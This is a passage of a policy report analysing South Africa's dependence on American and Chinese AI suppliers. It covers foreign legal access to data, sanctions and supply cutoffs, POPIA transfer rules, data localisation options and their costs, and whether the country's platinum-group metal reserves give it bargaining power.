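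South Africa is strongest at the top of the stack. In 2024 Lelapa AI, a Johannesburg company co-founded by Vukosi Marivate of the review panel, released InkubaLM, a small open model for five African languages, including isiZulu and isiXhosa. It has about 0.4 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. A model that small can't replace a general-purpose assistant, but it can run on cheap hardware and cover languages that foreign developers have neglected. Bramley Maetsa, who works on digital innovation at the energy company Sasol, also counts Rosman's institute at Wits and the University of Cape Town's African Compute Initiative among the country's credible foundations.

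In *Sovereignty AI*, Maetsa (2026) argued that ownership matters less than what he called control rights, such as the right to hold the encryption keys, set the price or move a workload if conditions change. President Ramaphosa has pointed to 55 data centres already built in South Africa, but Maetsa observed that a country can host infrastructure without controlling the terms of its use. His approach also makes the risks easier to separate, because a supplier may be able to read data, cut off a service or raise its price without being able to do all three.

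### Compelled access to data

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, even if the data is in another country. A prosecutor who wants the contents of an account normally needs a warrant from a judge. The provider can object, but it can use the Act's special procedure for objections only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. South Africa doesn't appear to have one.

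Congress passed the Act because of a case much like the Johannesburg hospital's. In 2013 American prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the law did not then cover data stored abroad. The case was before the Supreme Court when Congress changed the law, and prosecutors promptly got a new warrant. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Microsoft France's legal director whether he could guarantee that the company would never give French citizens' data to the American authorities without French consent. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

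Outside criminal investigations, American intelligence agencies have used Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person.

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 is broader and vaguer. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and it makes no exception for data held abroad. Huawei has long denied that the law could force it to spy on customers, but a South African customer could hardly find out if it did. An American company can fight an order in open court, as Microsoft did for more than four years. There is no comparable record of a Chinese company resisting China's intelligence services.

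The best-known African precedent is the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and a Chinese company built. In January 2018 *Le Monde* reported that the building's computer system had sent data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied much of the equipment. China called the report absurd, and the African Union's leadership publicly played it down. If *Le Monde* was right, the data was copied covertly rather than obtained through a legal demand, so better laws in Ethiopia would not have prevented it.

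For most South African data, the risk from American technology is better documented than the risk from Chinese technology, which is harder to measure. ADF Magazine quotes a Kenyan education entrepreneur who avoids DeepSeek because he thinks Western developers protect data more reliably. His judgement is reasonable for his pupils' data, but it would be less obviously so for a South African diplomat's files on a dispute with Washington.

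### Interrupted supply

A supplier can quickly cut off a cloud account or an online model, because customers need its continued permission to use them. Ending hardware sales to South Africa would take longer to have an effect. A server already running in Pretoria will keep running for years, but its owner will have trouble repairing or replacing it.

Calvin Huang, who heads solution architecture for Huawei Cloud in South Africa, told Cline that Huawei was once one of Amazon's five or so largest cloud customers. He said that after the United States imposed sanctions on Huawei, Amazon gave it 30 days to leave. Huang uses this story to sell an alternative to American clouds, so he has a reason to exaggerate how abrupt the cutoff was, but the sanctions are publicly documented.

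The International Criminal Court is a closer parallel for a public institution. In February 2025, Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and in May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole. Such sanctions can disrupt the work of a country or ministry without naming it, because American companies cannot legally provide services to a sanctioned person.

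South Africa's risk of something similar depends partly on its relations with Washington, which have been poor since early 2025. That February Trump ordered a halt to aid, citing South Africa's land expropriation law and its genocide case against Israel. His government expelled the South African ambassador in March. In July a committee of the US House of Representatives approved a bill that would require the administration to identify South African officials for possible sanctions. The administration then imposed a 30% tariff on many South African goods in August and boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November.

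None of these measures cuts off chips or cloud services, and Washington might not want to do that. Since July 2025, its policy has been to export complete packages of American AI technology, partly to keep customers from buying Chinese ones. An embargo would send South African customers to Huawei. Ramaphosa's visit to Silicon Valley in November 2026 also suggests that business relations are better than diplomatic ones. A general cut-off therefore looks unlikely. Sanctions on a few officials or a state company seem more plausible, and they could still leave a public body without its email or cloud account at short notice.

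US rules on chip exports have changed quickly even without a dispute with South Africa. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The limit for each country in South Africa's group was roughly 50,000 GPUs over about three years. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main provisions took effect. The remaining controls target China and companies headquartered there, wherever those companies operate. Microsoft could therefore install Nvidia's best chips in Johannesburg without the licence that Huawei would need to do the same.

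When it dropped the cap, the US Commerce Department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The department was unlikely to prosecute a South African clinic, but a bank with business in New York would have more reason to worry and might avoid Huawei's AI services for that reason alone. American rules can therefore limit what South Africans buy from China as well as from the United States.

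On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls, covering 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, and it exempts technology already public through open-source releases. For the DeepSeek bundle, this probably means Huawei could go on hosting the models DeepSeek has already released. If DeepSeek kept a future model private, Huawei might need a licence to install it in Johannesburg, though South Africans could still use it on servers in China. If Beijing adopts the rule in this form, it will be easier to get the newest Chinese models by sending data to China than by keeping it in South Africa.

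Domestic politics in the supplier's country can also interrupt a service. Tseng notes that Chinese AI companies switched off image recognition during China's university entrance examination to stop pupils from cheating. If the Johannesburg doctor with the chest X-ray had been using an application that relied on one of those services, she would have lost image recognition for reasons unrelated to South Africa.

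### One-sided prices and terms

A supplier can raise its price until leaving becomes cheaper than staying. Suppose a department plans over five years and would have to spend R10 million to move its records to a rival, retrain its staff and rewrite its software. Its current supplier can charge nearly R2 million a year more than the rival before the department would save money by moving. The supplier can also change the contract terms, because a department that can't afford to leave will accept conditions it would have rejected at the start.

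South Africa has its own precedent in GovChat, a platform that let citizens contact government through WhatsApp. In 2020 WhatsApp's owner, now called Meta, moved to remove GovChat from the service for breaking terms that the company itself had written. The Competition Tribunal temporarily blocked the removal in 2021, and the Competition Commission brought a case against Meta for abuse of dominance in 2022. South African law therefore gave GovChat some protection against a foreign supplier, but GovChat had to go to court to keep using the channel on which it had built its whole service.

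When Microsoft announced its R5.4 billion investment, it said that its own AI Access Principles would govern the AI infrastructure it operates in South Africa. Those principles promise broad access to its technology, which is welcome, but Microsoft wrote them and can change them. Adams is right that African governments have had little part in shaping the terms US cloud companies offer.

Chinese suppliers can change their terms as well. Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 some Chinese AI developers had raised prices and stopped selling unlimited-use subscriptions. DeepSeek expected to cut the price of its V4-Pro model later in the year, but only as Huawei produced more of its new Ascend 950 processors. A South African firm that chose DeepSeek for its price therefore also depends on Huawei's chip production.

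For new customers, this risk is smaller than it appears, because American and Chinese companies are competing for them. Huawei says it can offer flexible terms without a minimum commitment because it makes its own hardware, and BCX bills in rand, which protects customers if the currency falls. The risk falls mainly on customers who accepted a good offer years ago and can no longer easily switch providers.

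### Split technical standards

South Africa could also lose out if American and Chinese technology became incompatible. Ralph Mupita, head of the mobile operator MTN and deputy head of the operators' trade association, the GSMA, warned in Spain in March 2026 that the industry might end up with "bifurcated standards for 6G", the next generation of mobile networks. He said split supply chains and smaller economies of scale could leave African countries further behind, TechCentral reported.

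All manufacturers build 4G and 5G equipment to one international standard. A factory can sell the same phone or antenna almost anywhere, which spreads design costs over billions of customers. If there were two standards, each would have a smaller market and higher unit costs. China and the United States are large enough to absorb those costs, but South Africa would have to choose one standard or pay for both so that visitors' phones still worked.

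South Africa has experienced dependence on a foreign technology before, on a smaller scale. Neotel, which launched in the 2000s as a competitor to the fixed-line monopoly Telkom, built its wireless network on CDMA, a standard with American origins, while the mobile operators used the European GSM standard. Ordinary GSM phones did not work on Neotel's network, and its customers had far fewer devices to choose from. CDMA later fell out of use almost everywhere, and Neotel's network had to be shut down.

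The split Mupita described is still only a possibility, because the industry has not yet settled 6G, but in AI it has already started. Developers usually write software for Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, while Huawei's chips need a different one, called CANN. In April 2026 TechCentral reported that DeepSeek's V4 would run on Huawei chips. Engineers can move a model between the two kinds of chip, and someone has usually already done this for popular open-weight models. A university that has written its own code for one kind of chip would have to convert that code itself to use the other.

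American restrictions on foreign technology can also affect South Africa. The United States banned the import and sale of new foreign-made internet routers in March 2026. The ban doesn't apply in South Africa, but manufacturers that lose the American market will have less reason to design products for it. In 2019, when American sanctions first threatened Huawei's supplies, the heads of South Africa's four largest telecom operators asked President Ramaphosa to step in because they were relying on the company for 5G. He publicly took Huawei's side and said South Africa could not let a fight between the United States and China hold back its economy.

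### A provincial health department's chatbot

Suppose a provincial health department has a South African developer build a chatbot that reminds tuberculosis patients to take their medicine and answers their questions in isiZulu. Patients reach it through WhatsApp, and it runs an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud in Johannesburg. The data centre draws power from Eskom, the state electricity company, and the local mobile operator uses Huawei equipment.

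| Layer | Supplier and state | Who could read messages | Who could stop the service | Who could raise the price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Eskom, South Africa | Nobody | Eskom, through power cuts | Eskom, with the regulator's approval |
| Mobile network | Local operator, South Africa; Huawei, China | Normally nobody, because of encryption; the operator sees who connects and when | The operator at once; Huawei or China slowly, by withholding parts and updates | The operator; Huawei at the next equipment purchase |
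| Messaging | Meta, United States | Meta, if it hosts the department's account; American courts through Meta | Meta; the US government through sanctions | Meta |
| Chips | Nvidia, United States | Nobody, in normal use | The US government, by blocking replacements | Nvidia, through Microsoft's costs |
| Data centre and cloud | Microsoft, United States | Microsoft; American and South African courts through Microsoft | Microsoft; the US government through sanctions | Microsoft |
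| Model | OpenAI through Microsoft, United States | Microsoft, while the model processes a message | Microsoft or OpenAI, by retiring the model | Microsoft |
| Application | Developer, South Africa | The developer; South African courts | The developer | The developer, when the contract ends |

American companies supply four of the seven layers. An American court could demand the patients' messages from Microsoft and perhaps from Meta, and the patients and the province might not be told. Most of these powers will never be used against a tuberculosis service, and the most common cause of interruptions over the past decade has been domestic, because Eskom couldn't generate enough electricity.

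The department could instead use Huawei's bundle and run a DeepSeek model on Huawei's cloud, without Nvidia, Microsoft or OpenAI. Huawei makes its own servers, storage, network switches and cloud software, so a single Chinese company would supply most of the technology between the patient's phone and the answer. The province would be exposed to China's intelligence law instead of the American CLOUD Act. Meta would still carry the messages, and American sanctions on Huawei could affect repairs and new chips.

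Using DeepSeek's model would give the province some independence, because DeepSeek has published the weights and can't withdraw copies already downloaded. If Huawei raised its price, the department could move the same model to another host, and the chatbot would answer much as before. With the OpenAI model, the department would have to find a replacement and test again whether the new model's isiZulu was good enough for medical advice.

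Either way, the province would need time to move. Amazon gave Huawei 30 days, and Huawei had its own engineers and made its own servers. A provincial health department would have to advertise a tender before signing a contract with a new supplier, and the tender process alone usually takes months.

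## Would the proposed data sovereignty measures reduce the dependence?

The measures would reduce foreign control over South Africa's data much more than the country's dependence on foreign technology. The Johannesburg hospital could keep its X-rays out of reach of most foreign courts and suppliers by using the right encryption or running its own server. But no measure in the withdrawn draft would give the country a new source of chips, and storing data inside the country, the simplest measure, would reduce dependence the least.

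The draft policy mostly relied on existing rules, so the effect of its proposals depends on what POPIA and the National Policy on Data and Cloud require.

### What POPIA requires before data goes abroad

Section 72 of POPIA governs transfers of personal information to other countries. Suppose the hospital wants to send X-rays to a specialist firm in Ireland. The hospital is the "responsible party", the Act's term for whoever decides why and how to use the data. It needs one of the five grounds that Coetzee (2024), in *Cross-Border Data Flows and the Protection of Personal Information Act*, sets out:

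- a law, a contract or a corporate group's binding rules oblige the recipient to protect the data about as well as POPIA does, including when passing it on to another country;
- the patient consents;
- the hospital needs to make the transfer to perform a contract with the patient;
- the transfer is necessary for a contract with someone else that is in the patient's interest;
- the transfer benefits the patient, who would probably agree but can't practicably give consent, for instance because of unconsciousness.

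Ireland is an easy case because section 72 of POPIA follows an older European directive. Health data is harder to send elsewhere. Fasken's *Health Data Under the Microscope* (2026) explains that POPIA generally prohibits processing it unless an exception applies. The hospital would also need the Information Regulator's permission before sending it to a country without adequate protection.

The hospital has to judge for itself which countries protect data adequately. The European Commission makes that decision for everyone in Europe, but Coetzee found nothing in POPIA that gives the Regulator this role. Michalsons suggested that a guidance note from the Regulator might contain findings on particular countries. These would probably be only advisory, because guidance can't override the Act. In May 2026 the law firm Werksmans reported that the Regulator still planned to publish the note. The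 legal commentary on Afriwise called section 72 "comparatively undeveloped" and concluded that the draft AI policy would not improve it.

The biggest weakness for sovereignty is that a contract between two companies doesn't bind a foreign government. The European Court of Justice considered this problem after Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The Irish regulator found that the standard contract gave him rights against the companies but none against the American authorities. The court let companies keep using such contracts only if they also checked that the destination country's protection matched Europe's. Coetzee points out that section 72, read literally, doesn't require this check. A South African data exporter may therefore rely on a contract that the receiving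 country's government can ignore.

If the X-ray stays in Johannesburg, the hospital hasn't transferred it abroad, so section 72 doesn't apply. The cloud company might later send the X-ray to its American parent, but the section covers transfers by responsible parties and doesn't clearly cover the "operators" that process data for them. Another section requires operators to keep the data confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and it's unclear whether American law would count.

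A patient's remedy would also be against the hospital. The *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (LawLibrary, 2013) directs both enforcement notices and claims for damages at the responsible party. The patient wouldn't have to prove negligence, but the hospital could argue that compliance was not reasonably practicable. That might be a good defence if an American court had sent its order to the cloud company without telling the hospital.

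### How the cloud policy lost most of its localisation rules

The government's 2021 draft cloud policy would have gone much further (*Government Gazette*, 2021). It would have required organisations to process and store all data classed as critical information infrastructure inside South Africa. Anyone sending citizens' data abroad would have had to keep a copy in South Africa for law enforcement. Data generated in South Africa would have been "the property of South Africa", wherever the technology company had its headquarters.

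Little of this remained in the final version, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2024). According to Baker McKenzie's *Key Data & Cybersecurity Laws* (2024), the only localisation rule left covers government data concerning national security and sovereignty. Michalsons calls the rule "effectively a data localisation or data sovereignty law". That is too strong, because the rule is a clause in a policy that binds no company.

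The remaining rule is also limited. The 2021 draft covered both processing and storage, but the final rule covers only storage. It applies to the infrastructure's location, not its owner, so a ministry could comply while keeping secret files in Microsoft's Johannesburg data centre. The same policy requires officials to classify digital government data as public, confidential, secret or top secret, but it doesn't link the storage rule to those classes. Officials therefore have to guess whether, for example, a confidential tax file concerns sovereignty.

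There were good reasons to retreat. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies noted that multinationals need to move data between countries and that South Africa wants their investment. It also wanted to support trade within Africa. The 2021 rules would not have secured much control anyway. A local copy gives South African police something to search, but the foreign copy stays abroad. A declaration that data belongs to South Africa would have been hard to enforce against a company with no assets there.

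The policy's legal standing was uncertain too. Afriwise's *Data protection considerations in the National Policy on Data and Cloud* (2024) reported that Cabinet still had to approve it. Nearly two years later, the AI draft proposed to protect cross-border data by "implementing" the policy, which suggests that the department hadn't finished implementing it.

### Local storage

The draft's measures fall into five groups, if its wish to protect data sovereignty in procurement is taken to include contracts for a "sovereign cloud", meaning a cloud service with special guarantees of local control. Their effects on the four main risks differ a great deal:

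| Measure | Foreign access to data | Interrupted supply | One-sided prices | Split standards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local storage with a foreign-owned company | Foreign orders still reach the company | Helps if cables fail, not if the company closes the account | May rise, because fewer suppliers qualify | No effect |
| State-owned data centre | Much lower | No cloud account to lose, but imported chips | No cloud fees, but hardware and software bills | Depends on the equipment |
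| Sovereign cloud contract with customer-held keys | Low for stored files, higher for files in use | Notice periods help, but sanctions override them | The contract can cap them | The contract can require portable formats |
| Regional AI factories | Lower if the operator is South African | Same imported chips | Probably high at small scale | May tie users to one chip maker |
| Federated African cloud | More governments with a possible claim | Spare capacity elsewhere, but the same chips | Joint buying may help | Partners can agree on common formats |

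Local storage has practical benefits. A South African court can order a search of a building in Johannesburg and seize the assets of a local subsidiary that disobeys. Data stored in the country also remains available if undersea cables fail, as several did off West Africa in March 2024, provided the service doesn't need to contact a computer abroad.

Storing data locally doesn't stop foreign orders, because the American CLOUD Act depends on who controls a file, and a parent company in Seattle that can retrieve a file from Johannesburg probably controls it. South Africa could forbid the local subsidiary to comply, but the company would then have to break one country's law or the other's. France has had a law of this kind since 1968, and the US Supreme Court held in 1987 that it doesn't prevent American courts from ordering disclosure. The 2021 *Government Gazette* text partly recognised the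 problem, stating that even locally stored data was mostly in the hands of international technology giants.

### State-owned data centres

In 2021 the government wanted a state computing centre that would combine the capacity of the CSIR and the State Information Technology Agency (SITA), with two more centres as backups. *State scraps plan for own cloud data centres* (Ndlovu, 2024) reports that by 2024 the department had decided to have SITA buy cloud services from industry instead. The department warned that the cost of building and running such centres could turn them into "white elephants", and doubted that the state could compete with private employers for skilled staff.

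Two years later, the same department's AI draft proposed national data centres again. It didn't specify whether the state would own them or give a reason why the earlier objections no longer applied. The department may have intended a public-private arrangement, but then the operator's nationality would matter and the draft should have mentioned it.

A data centre that the state owns and runs would largely solve the problem of foreign orders, since no foreign company would control the files. No foreign company could suspend the hospital's account either. But the processors would still come from Nvidia, AMD or Huawei, and the state would have to replace them about every five years. Owning the machines would therefore delay the effect of an embargo but not prevent it.

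The state would also still need foreign software. After the American company Broadcom bought VMware in 2023, it stopped selling permanent licences for VMware's software, which many organisations use to run their own data centres, and moved customers to subscriptions. Many reported far higher bills. Owning their buildings and servers did not protect them from a supplier's pricing. Open-source software would reduce this risk, but the state would need engineers to maintain it.

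Public ownership can also make a service less reliable. The 2024 policy sets a minimum uptime of 99.995% for data centres that government uses, which allows about 26 minutes of downtime a year. In June 2024 attackers disabled the systems of the National Health Laboratory Service, the state body that tests samples for public hospitals, and deleted backups. Doctors had to get urgent results by telephone. The following year Malatsi changed SITA's regulations so that departments could buy elsewhere if the agency was too slow or expensive. A health department might reasonably decide that an American court order is a smaller danger to its patients than a badly run public data centre.

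### Sovereign cloud contracts and encryption keys

Maetsa wants contracts for important public systems to cover jurisdiction, audits, encryption keys and the right to leave. This is more promising than local storage because the customer can choose terms for each risk.

Encryption does the most to prevent foreign access. A cloud company normally encrypts stored files but also holds the keys, so it can decrypt a file if a court orders it to. Some customers create their own keys but store them with the cloud company, which gives limited protection because the company still has the keys. If a hospital keeps the only keys on a device in its own building, the company can hand over only scrambled data. The hospital must then guard the keys, because it cannot recover the files without them.

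Encryption protects data less when an AI model processes it than when it is only stored. An ordinary model can't read an encrypted X-ray, so the hospital has to release the key, and the unencrypted image is in the cloud company's computer while the model reads it. Newer processors from Intel, AMD and Nvidia can shield data in use from the cloud company's staff, which makes the hospital less dependent on an American cloud company but more dependent on an American chip designer.

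Customer-held keys don't keep a service running. If the supplier closes the hospital's account, the hospital keeps its keys but loses access to the files they decrypt. To keep working, it needs a current copy of those files elsewhere and software that can run on another company's machines. A contract can require notice before closure and help with moving, and it can fix prices for several years. These terms work well against a supplier that wants more money, but much less well against sanctions, because an American company can't honour a promise of 12 months' notice if its government forbids the service.

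Having a local company run the cloud service would reduce the dependence further. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software in its own data centres. It would be harder to show in an American court that Microsoft controls Bleu's files, but Bleu still needs Microsoft's updates. A South African telecom operator could try something similar, though the country's smaller market might not support the cost.

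The 2024 policy takes a modest step towards making cloud providers easier to leave. Under the policy, providers should tell customers, before they sign, how much it would cost to move their data and how technically difficult it would be. This would help the hospital compare offers, but it wouldn't make any provider cheaper to leave.

### AI factories and a federated African cloud

The draft's regional AI factories would have added to private ones such as Cassava's. The South African technology group Altron announced another in October 2025, according to JURIST's *AI Sovereignty in South Africa* (2026). Like Cassava's, Altron's factory has a local operator but relies on Nvidia for processors and software. If the government followed this model in every province, South Africans would control more data centres but depend more on Nvidia, because developers would write more code for its chips.

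Dividing the same budget among several regions also has drawbacks, because each site needs its own power supply, cooling, security and specialists, and a large model may need more processors than one small site has. The argument for regional hubs is stronger if the aim is to train people and support local firms, although a university in Limpopo could do both with remote access to one well-equipped centre, as long as its connection was good.

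In a federated African cloud, partners in several countries would keep their own machines but share capacity under common rules. If the data centre in Johannesburg failed, the hospital might use one in Nairobi. That would help with a local power failure but not with a worldwide shortage of Nvidia chips. Common file formats and interfaces would make it easier to change suppliers, so this proposal has the best chance of reducing the risk from split standards.

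Data protection would be more complicated. Every transfer from South Africa would have to satisfy section 72, and the country hosting the data could have the power to demand it. The partners could avoid some transfers through federated learning, in which each hospital trains a model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model. Those changes can still reveal something about the patients, but much less than the records would. The draft didn't mention this method, although it would have suited the stated aim of sharing AI resources without giving up sovereignty.

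### Adams's three hosting options

So far the measures concern where data is and who runs the machines. Adams also considered the model, and offered three possible futures:

- Huawei hosts DeepSeek's models, which is cheap but may put data within reach of Chinese law.
- American developers provide closed models by remote access, which he considers more capable and more reliable in protecting data, but which leaves users completely dependent on the developer.
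- South Africans host open-weight models locally, under their own data rules and on infrastructure that meets minimum terms.

He argues that only local hosting of open-weight models creates sovereign capability. He's largely right about the model itself, since no developer can withdraw or reprice a copy that the hospital has downloaded. The hospital can also test that copy once and know that it won't change afterwards, which it can't know with remote access. With remote access, customer-held keys don't hide the X-ray from the developer, whose system must read it to answer.

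But "locally hosted" could also mean hosted on a machine rented from Microsoft in Johannesburg. An American court might still be able to demand the X-ray, even though the model is open and the data hasn't left the city. Adams's condition that the infrastructure meet minimum terms doesn't settle who should own it. Who owns the machine affects access to the data more than where the model comes from, so a Chinese model on a South African server can be safer than an American model on an American cloud.

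All three options need foreign chips, and the best open-weight models need many. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's R1 takes up 671 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 processors can hold. A clinic could run a much smaller model on a single graphics card, which may be enough for a narrow task such as reading chest X-rays. For general assistants, a South African cloud company that many institutions share is more realistic than a server in every hospital.

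South Africans would often depend on Chinese developers for new versions. An old copy keeps working, but after a few years it will be worse than what competitors use. DeepSeek could stop publishing its weights, or Beijing could restrict future releases, although China's proposed export controls exempt technology that is already public. This dependence is milder than relying on a cloud account, because South Africans could switch to open models from Google or the French company Mistral. Users would also inherit the developer's choices. DeepSeek's models avoid or slant some subjects that are sensitive in China, and running them in Pretoria doesn't by itself change that. The slant would matter in a model used to teach history, but hardly in one used to read X-rays.

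Adams also warns that a mix of suppliers without minimum terms combines the worst features of each. For example, a department that stores its data with one foreign company and buys a closed model from another depends on both. But a mix can also protect the department. If it can run the same open model on either Huawei's cloud or a South African one, and has tested moving between them, neither supplier can easily raise the price.

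### Which public services need sovereign terms?

Applying all these safeguards to every government website would be wasteful. Maetsa proposes classifying public AI systems by risk. Low-risk work could use an ordinary commercial cloud, while high-risk work would run only where South Africa could enforce its jurisdiction, audit the system and control data access and encryption. Nigeria's new cloud policy makes a similar distinction for data. It limits residency rules to defined categories of "sovereign data", according to Templars (2026), although those provisions still needed the president's approval when the policy came out in August.

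This is the most useful proposal considered here, but his high-risk category is too broad. It includes identity, justice, health, tax, social protection, policing, defence and critical infrastructure, which make up much of what the state does. A chatbot that gives a clinic's opening hours is also a health service, but it doesn't need the same protection as patient records. It would be better to classify each system by what would happen if a foreign government read its data or a supplier switched it off. The tuberculosis chatbot would need strong protection for its messages but could perhaps be offline for a day, whereas an emergency dispatch system could not.

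In JURIST, Shirley Genga, a researcher at the Free State Centre for Human Rights, argues that South Africa can't achieve AI sovereignty through data centres and AI factories unless it also passes laws specifically regulating AI. POPIA covers personal data, but not every stage of developing and using an AI system. She is right that data centres alone don't create legal rights. Without a rule requiring access for auditors, for example, even a South African operator could refuse to let anyone inspect its models.

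Her argument is less convincing where she says local storage puts data under a country's law, because other countries' laws can still apply to it. Maetsa makes the opposite point to Genga by arguing that POPIA can't create computing capacity where there is none. The two arguments are compatible. A law could require cloud companies to tell South African customers about foreign orders whenever they legally can, and the regulator could fine a local subsidiary that had valuable assets. But if the only suitable supplier threatened to leave, the regulator might hesitate to enforce the law.

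### What localisation costs

Keeping more computing in South Africa means using more of its electricity and water. Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in JURIST. That is nearly twice what South Africa generates in a year. The country's supply has improved since the 2024 cloud policy warned of shortages, but data centres need power day and night. Maetsa points to Teraco's 120-megawatt solar plant as a sign that the market is responding, but argues that private projects can't replace national planning of energy and transmission. He is right, since a solar plant produces nothing after dark, when a data centre needs the grid or very large batteries.

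JURIST cites a United Nations estimate that a one-megawatt data centre may use up to 25.5 million litres of water a year for cooling, comparable to the daily use of around 300,000 people. This is easy to misread because it compares a year of cooling with a day of household use. Over a full year, the same water would supply about 800 people. A 100-megawatt centre could therefore use as much water as 80,000 people, which would matter a lot in a dry municipality and much less in a wet one. Other cooling systems can use less water but often need more electricity.

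Small scale makes local services more expensive. Suppose a server running an AI model costs R3 million a year, including staff and power, and a cloud company charges R2 per question for a similar model. The server is cheaper only if people ask it more than 1.5 million questions a year. At 300,000 questions, each one costs R10. Hyperscalers spread their costs over customers around the world, but even they charge more in South Africa. Amazon's list prices for standard servers have been roughly 30% higher in Cape Town than in Virginia.

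Estimates for whole economies are less certain. In 2014 the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, simulated the effects of localisation and related data rules in six countries and the European Union. It estimated losses ranging from 0.1% of GDP in India to 1.7% in Vietnam. The study did not cover South Africa or measure what happened after governments passed such rules. Its results are also a better guide to broad rules like those of 2021 than to a narrow rule for security files.

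Unclear rules can be expensive too. Coetzee reports a concern among South African commentators that companies will pay for localisation that Parliament never required, simply because they can't tell whether section 72 allows them to transfer data abroad. In banking, the South African Reserve Bank's *Cloud computing and offshoring of data* (2025) opened a consultation in March 2025 on the benefits and risks of storing data abroad.

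Strict localisation would also conflict with the draft's plans for African cooperation. A South African insurer with customers in Namibia and Botswana can now serve all three countries from Johannesburg if it meets each country's data transfer rules. If all three required local storage, it would have to pay for three installations, two of them for fairly small markets. South Africa has more to lose from such rules than its neighbours, because businesses elsewhere in the region already rent capacity in its data centres.

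## Do South Africa's platinum reserves give it bargaining power over AI?

Platinum gives South Africa very little bargaining power over AI. Ruthenium, a rarer metal from the same mines, gives it somewhat more, but mainly over companies that make hard disks, not those that sell cloud services in Johannesburg. South Africa dominates the supply of both metals, and data centres need them, but AI equipment uses so little of the world's platinum that equipment makers could outbid jewellers and carmakers if the country withheld some.

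### Adams's argument

The claim that platinum is a bargaining chip comes from the article Adams published on 23 April 2026. Adams founded the firm ITLawCo and the South African Technology and Economic Competitiveness Initiative, and he advises companies on technology law and governance. His argument has three steps:

1. South Africa holds about 88% of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals (PGMs).
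2. AI hardware needs PGMs.
3. South Africa can therefore trade access to its metals for better terms from the suppliers of its AI.

Adams never explains the third step. He writes that the country's PGM leverage is "currently being transferred without meaningful condition", but he doesn't say what condition he would attach to platinum shipments or propose an export ban. His demands apply to cloud companies that want access to the South African market, so he may have meant the metals only to strengthen that bargain. Still, he treats all the other leverage as dependent on the Bushveld Complex, the vast deposit north of Johannesburg that contains most of the reserves.

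The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* republished an adapted version in May, but nobody else seems to have made the same case independently. The World Platinum Investment Council (WPIC), which the leading platinum producers formed to promote investment in the metal, comes closest. Its *Platinum Quarterly Q2 2026* (2026) describes PGMs as an enabler of AI infrastructure and observes that governments now use commodities to advance their regional agendas. But WPIC was writing for investors and did not suggest that South Africa could use its platinum to win better cloud contracts. In September, Global Times' *AI boom turns copper, aluminum and niche metals into 'compute metals'* (2026) included tin, tantalum, indium, germanium and gallium in its list, but no PGMs.

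### Reserves and yearly output

The 88% figure is slightly out of date. The latest US Geological Survey estimates, in Schulte's *Platinum-Group Metals* (2026), put South Africa's reserves at 63 million kilograms out of at least 76 million worldwide, or about 83%. Two years earlier the Survey gave the same 63 million out of 71 million, or nearly 89%, so Adams probably used an older edition. The share has since fallen because the Survey now counts more metal in Russia. WPIC's *Platinum Quarterly Q3 2026* (2026) gives a lower figure, 78% for the whole of Southern Africa, but any of these shares is large enough for Adams's argument.

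A bigger problem is that reserves are metal still in the ground. At the current rate of mining, South Africa's would last well over two centuries. They guarantee that the country will matter to the platinum market for a long time, but a manufacturer that needs platinum next month depends on what the mines and refineries deliver this year. South Africa's share of that varies a lot from metal to metal:

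| Metal | South Africa's share of mine output, 2025 | Main competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platinum | 71% | Russia 12%, Zimbabwe 11% |
| Palladium | 37% | Russia 44%, Canada and Zimbabwe 8% each |
| Ruthenium | Over 90% | Zimbabwe, Russia |
| Rhodium and iridium | Roughly 80% or more | Zimbabwe, Russia |

The platinum and palladium shares follow from Schulte's output figures. The ruthenium share comes from *PGM Fact Sheet Ruthenium* (2026), which consultants wrote for the International Platinum Group Metals Association (IPA), a trade body. The sixth metal, osmium, has almost no commercial use.

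South Africa's refineries also process most of Zimbabwe's metal, which strengthens its position slightly, but recycling weakens it more. Counting scrap from old cars, jewellery and electronics as supply, WPIC expects South Africa to produce about 4 million of the 7.35 million ounces of platinum that reach the market in 2026, or 54%. The first step of Adams's argument therefore holds for platinum and even more for ruthenium, but not for palladium, of which Russia is the largest producer.

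### What the metals do in a data centre

An AI processor contains hardly any PGMs. Its wiring is mostly copper, although IPA expects chip makers to use more ruthenium in the finest connections as devices shrink. Most of the PGMs are in the equipment around the processor or in the factories that make that equipment.

A hard disk stores data on a spinning platter coated with tiny magnetic grains. Manufacturers add platinum to the grains' alloy so that each grain keeps its magnetic direction, and put a film of ruthenium underneath so that the grains line up properly as they form. AI developers keep much of their data on hard disks because solid-state drives, which store data on chips, cost more for the same capacity.

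Ruthenium also goes into chip resistors, which limit current on a circuit board. Manufacturers print these resistors with a ruthenium oxide paste. Some connectors have palladium plating, and some ceramic capacitors, which steady the power supply to a chip, also contain palladium.

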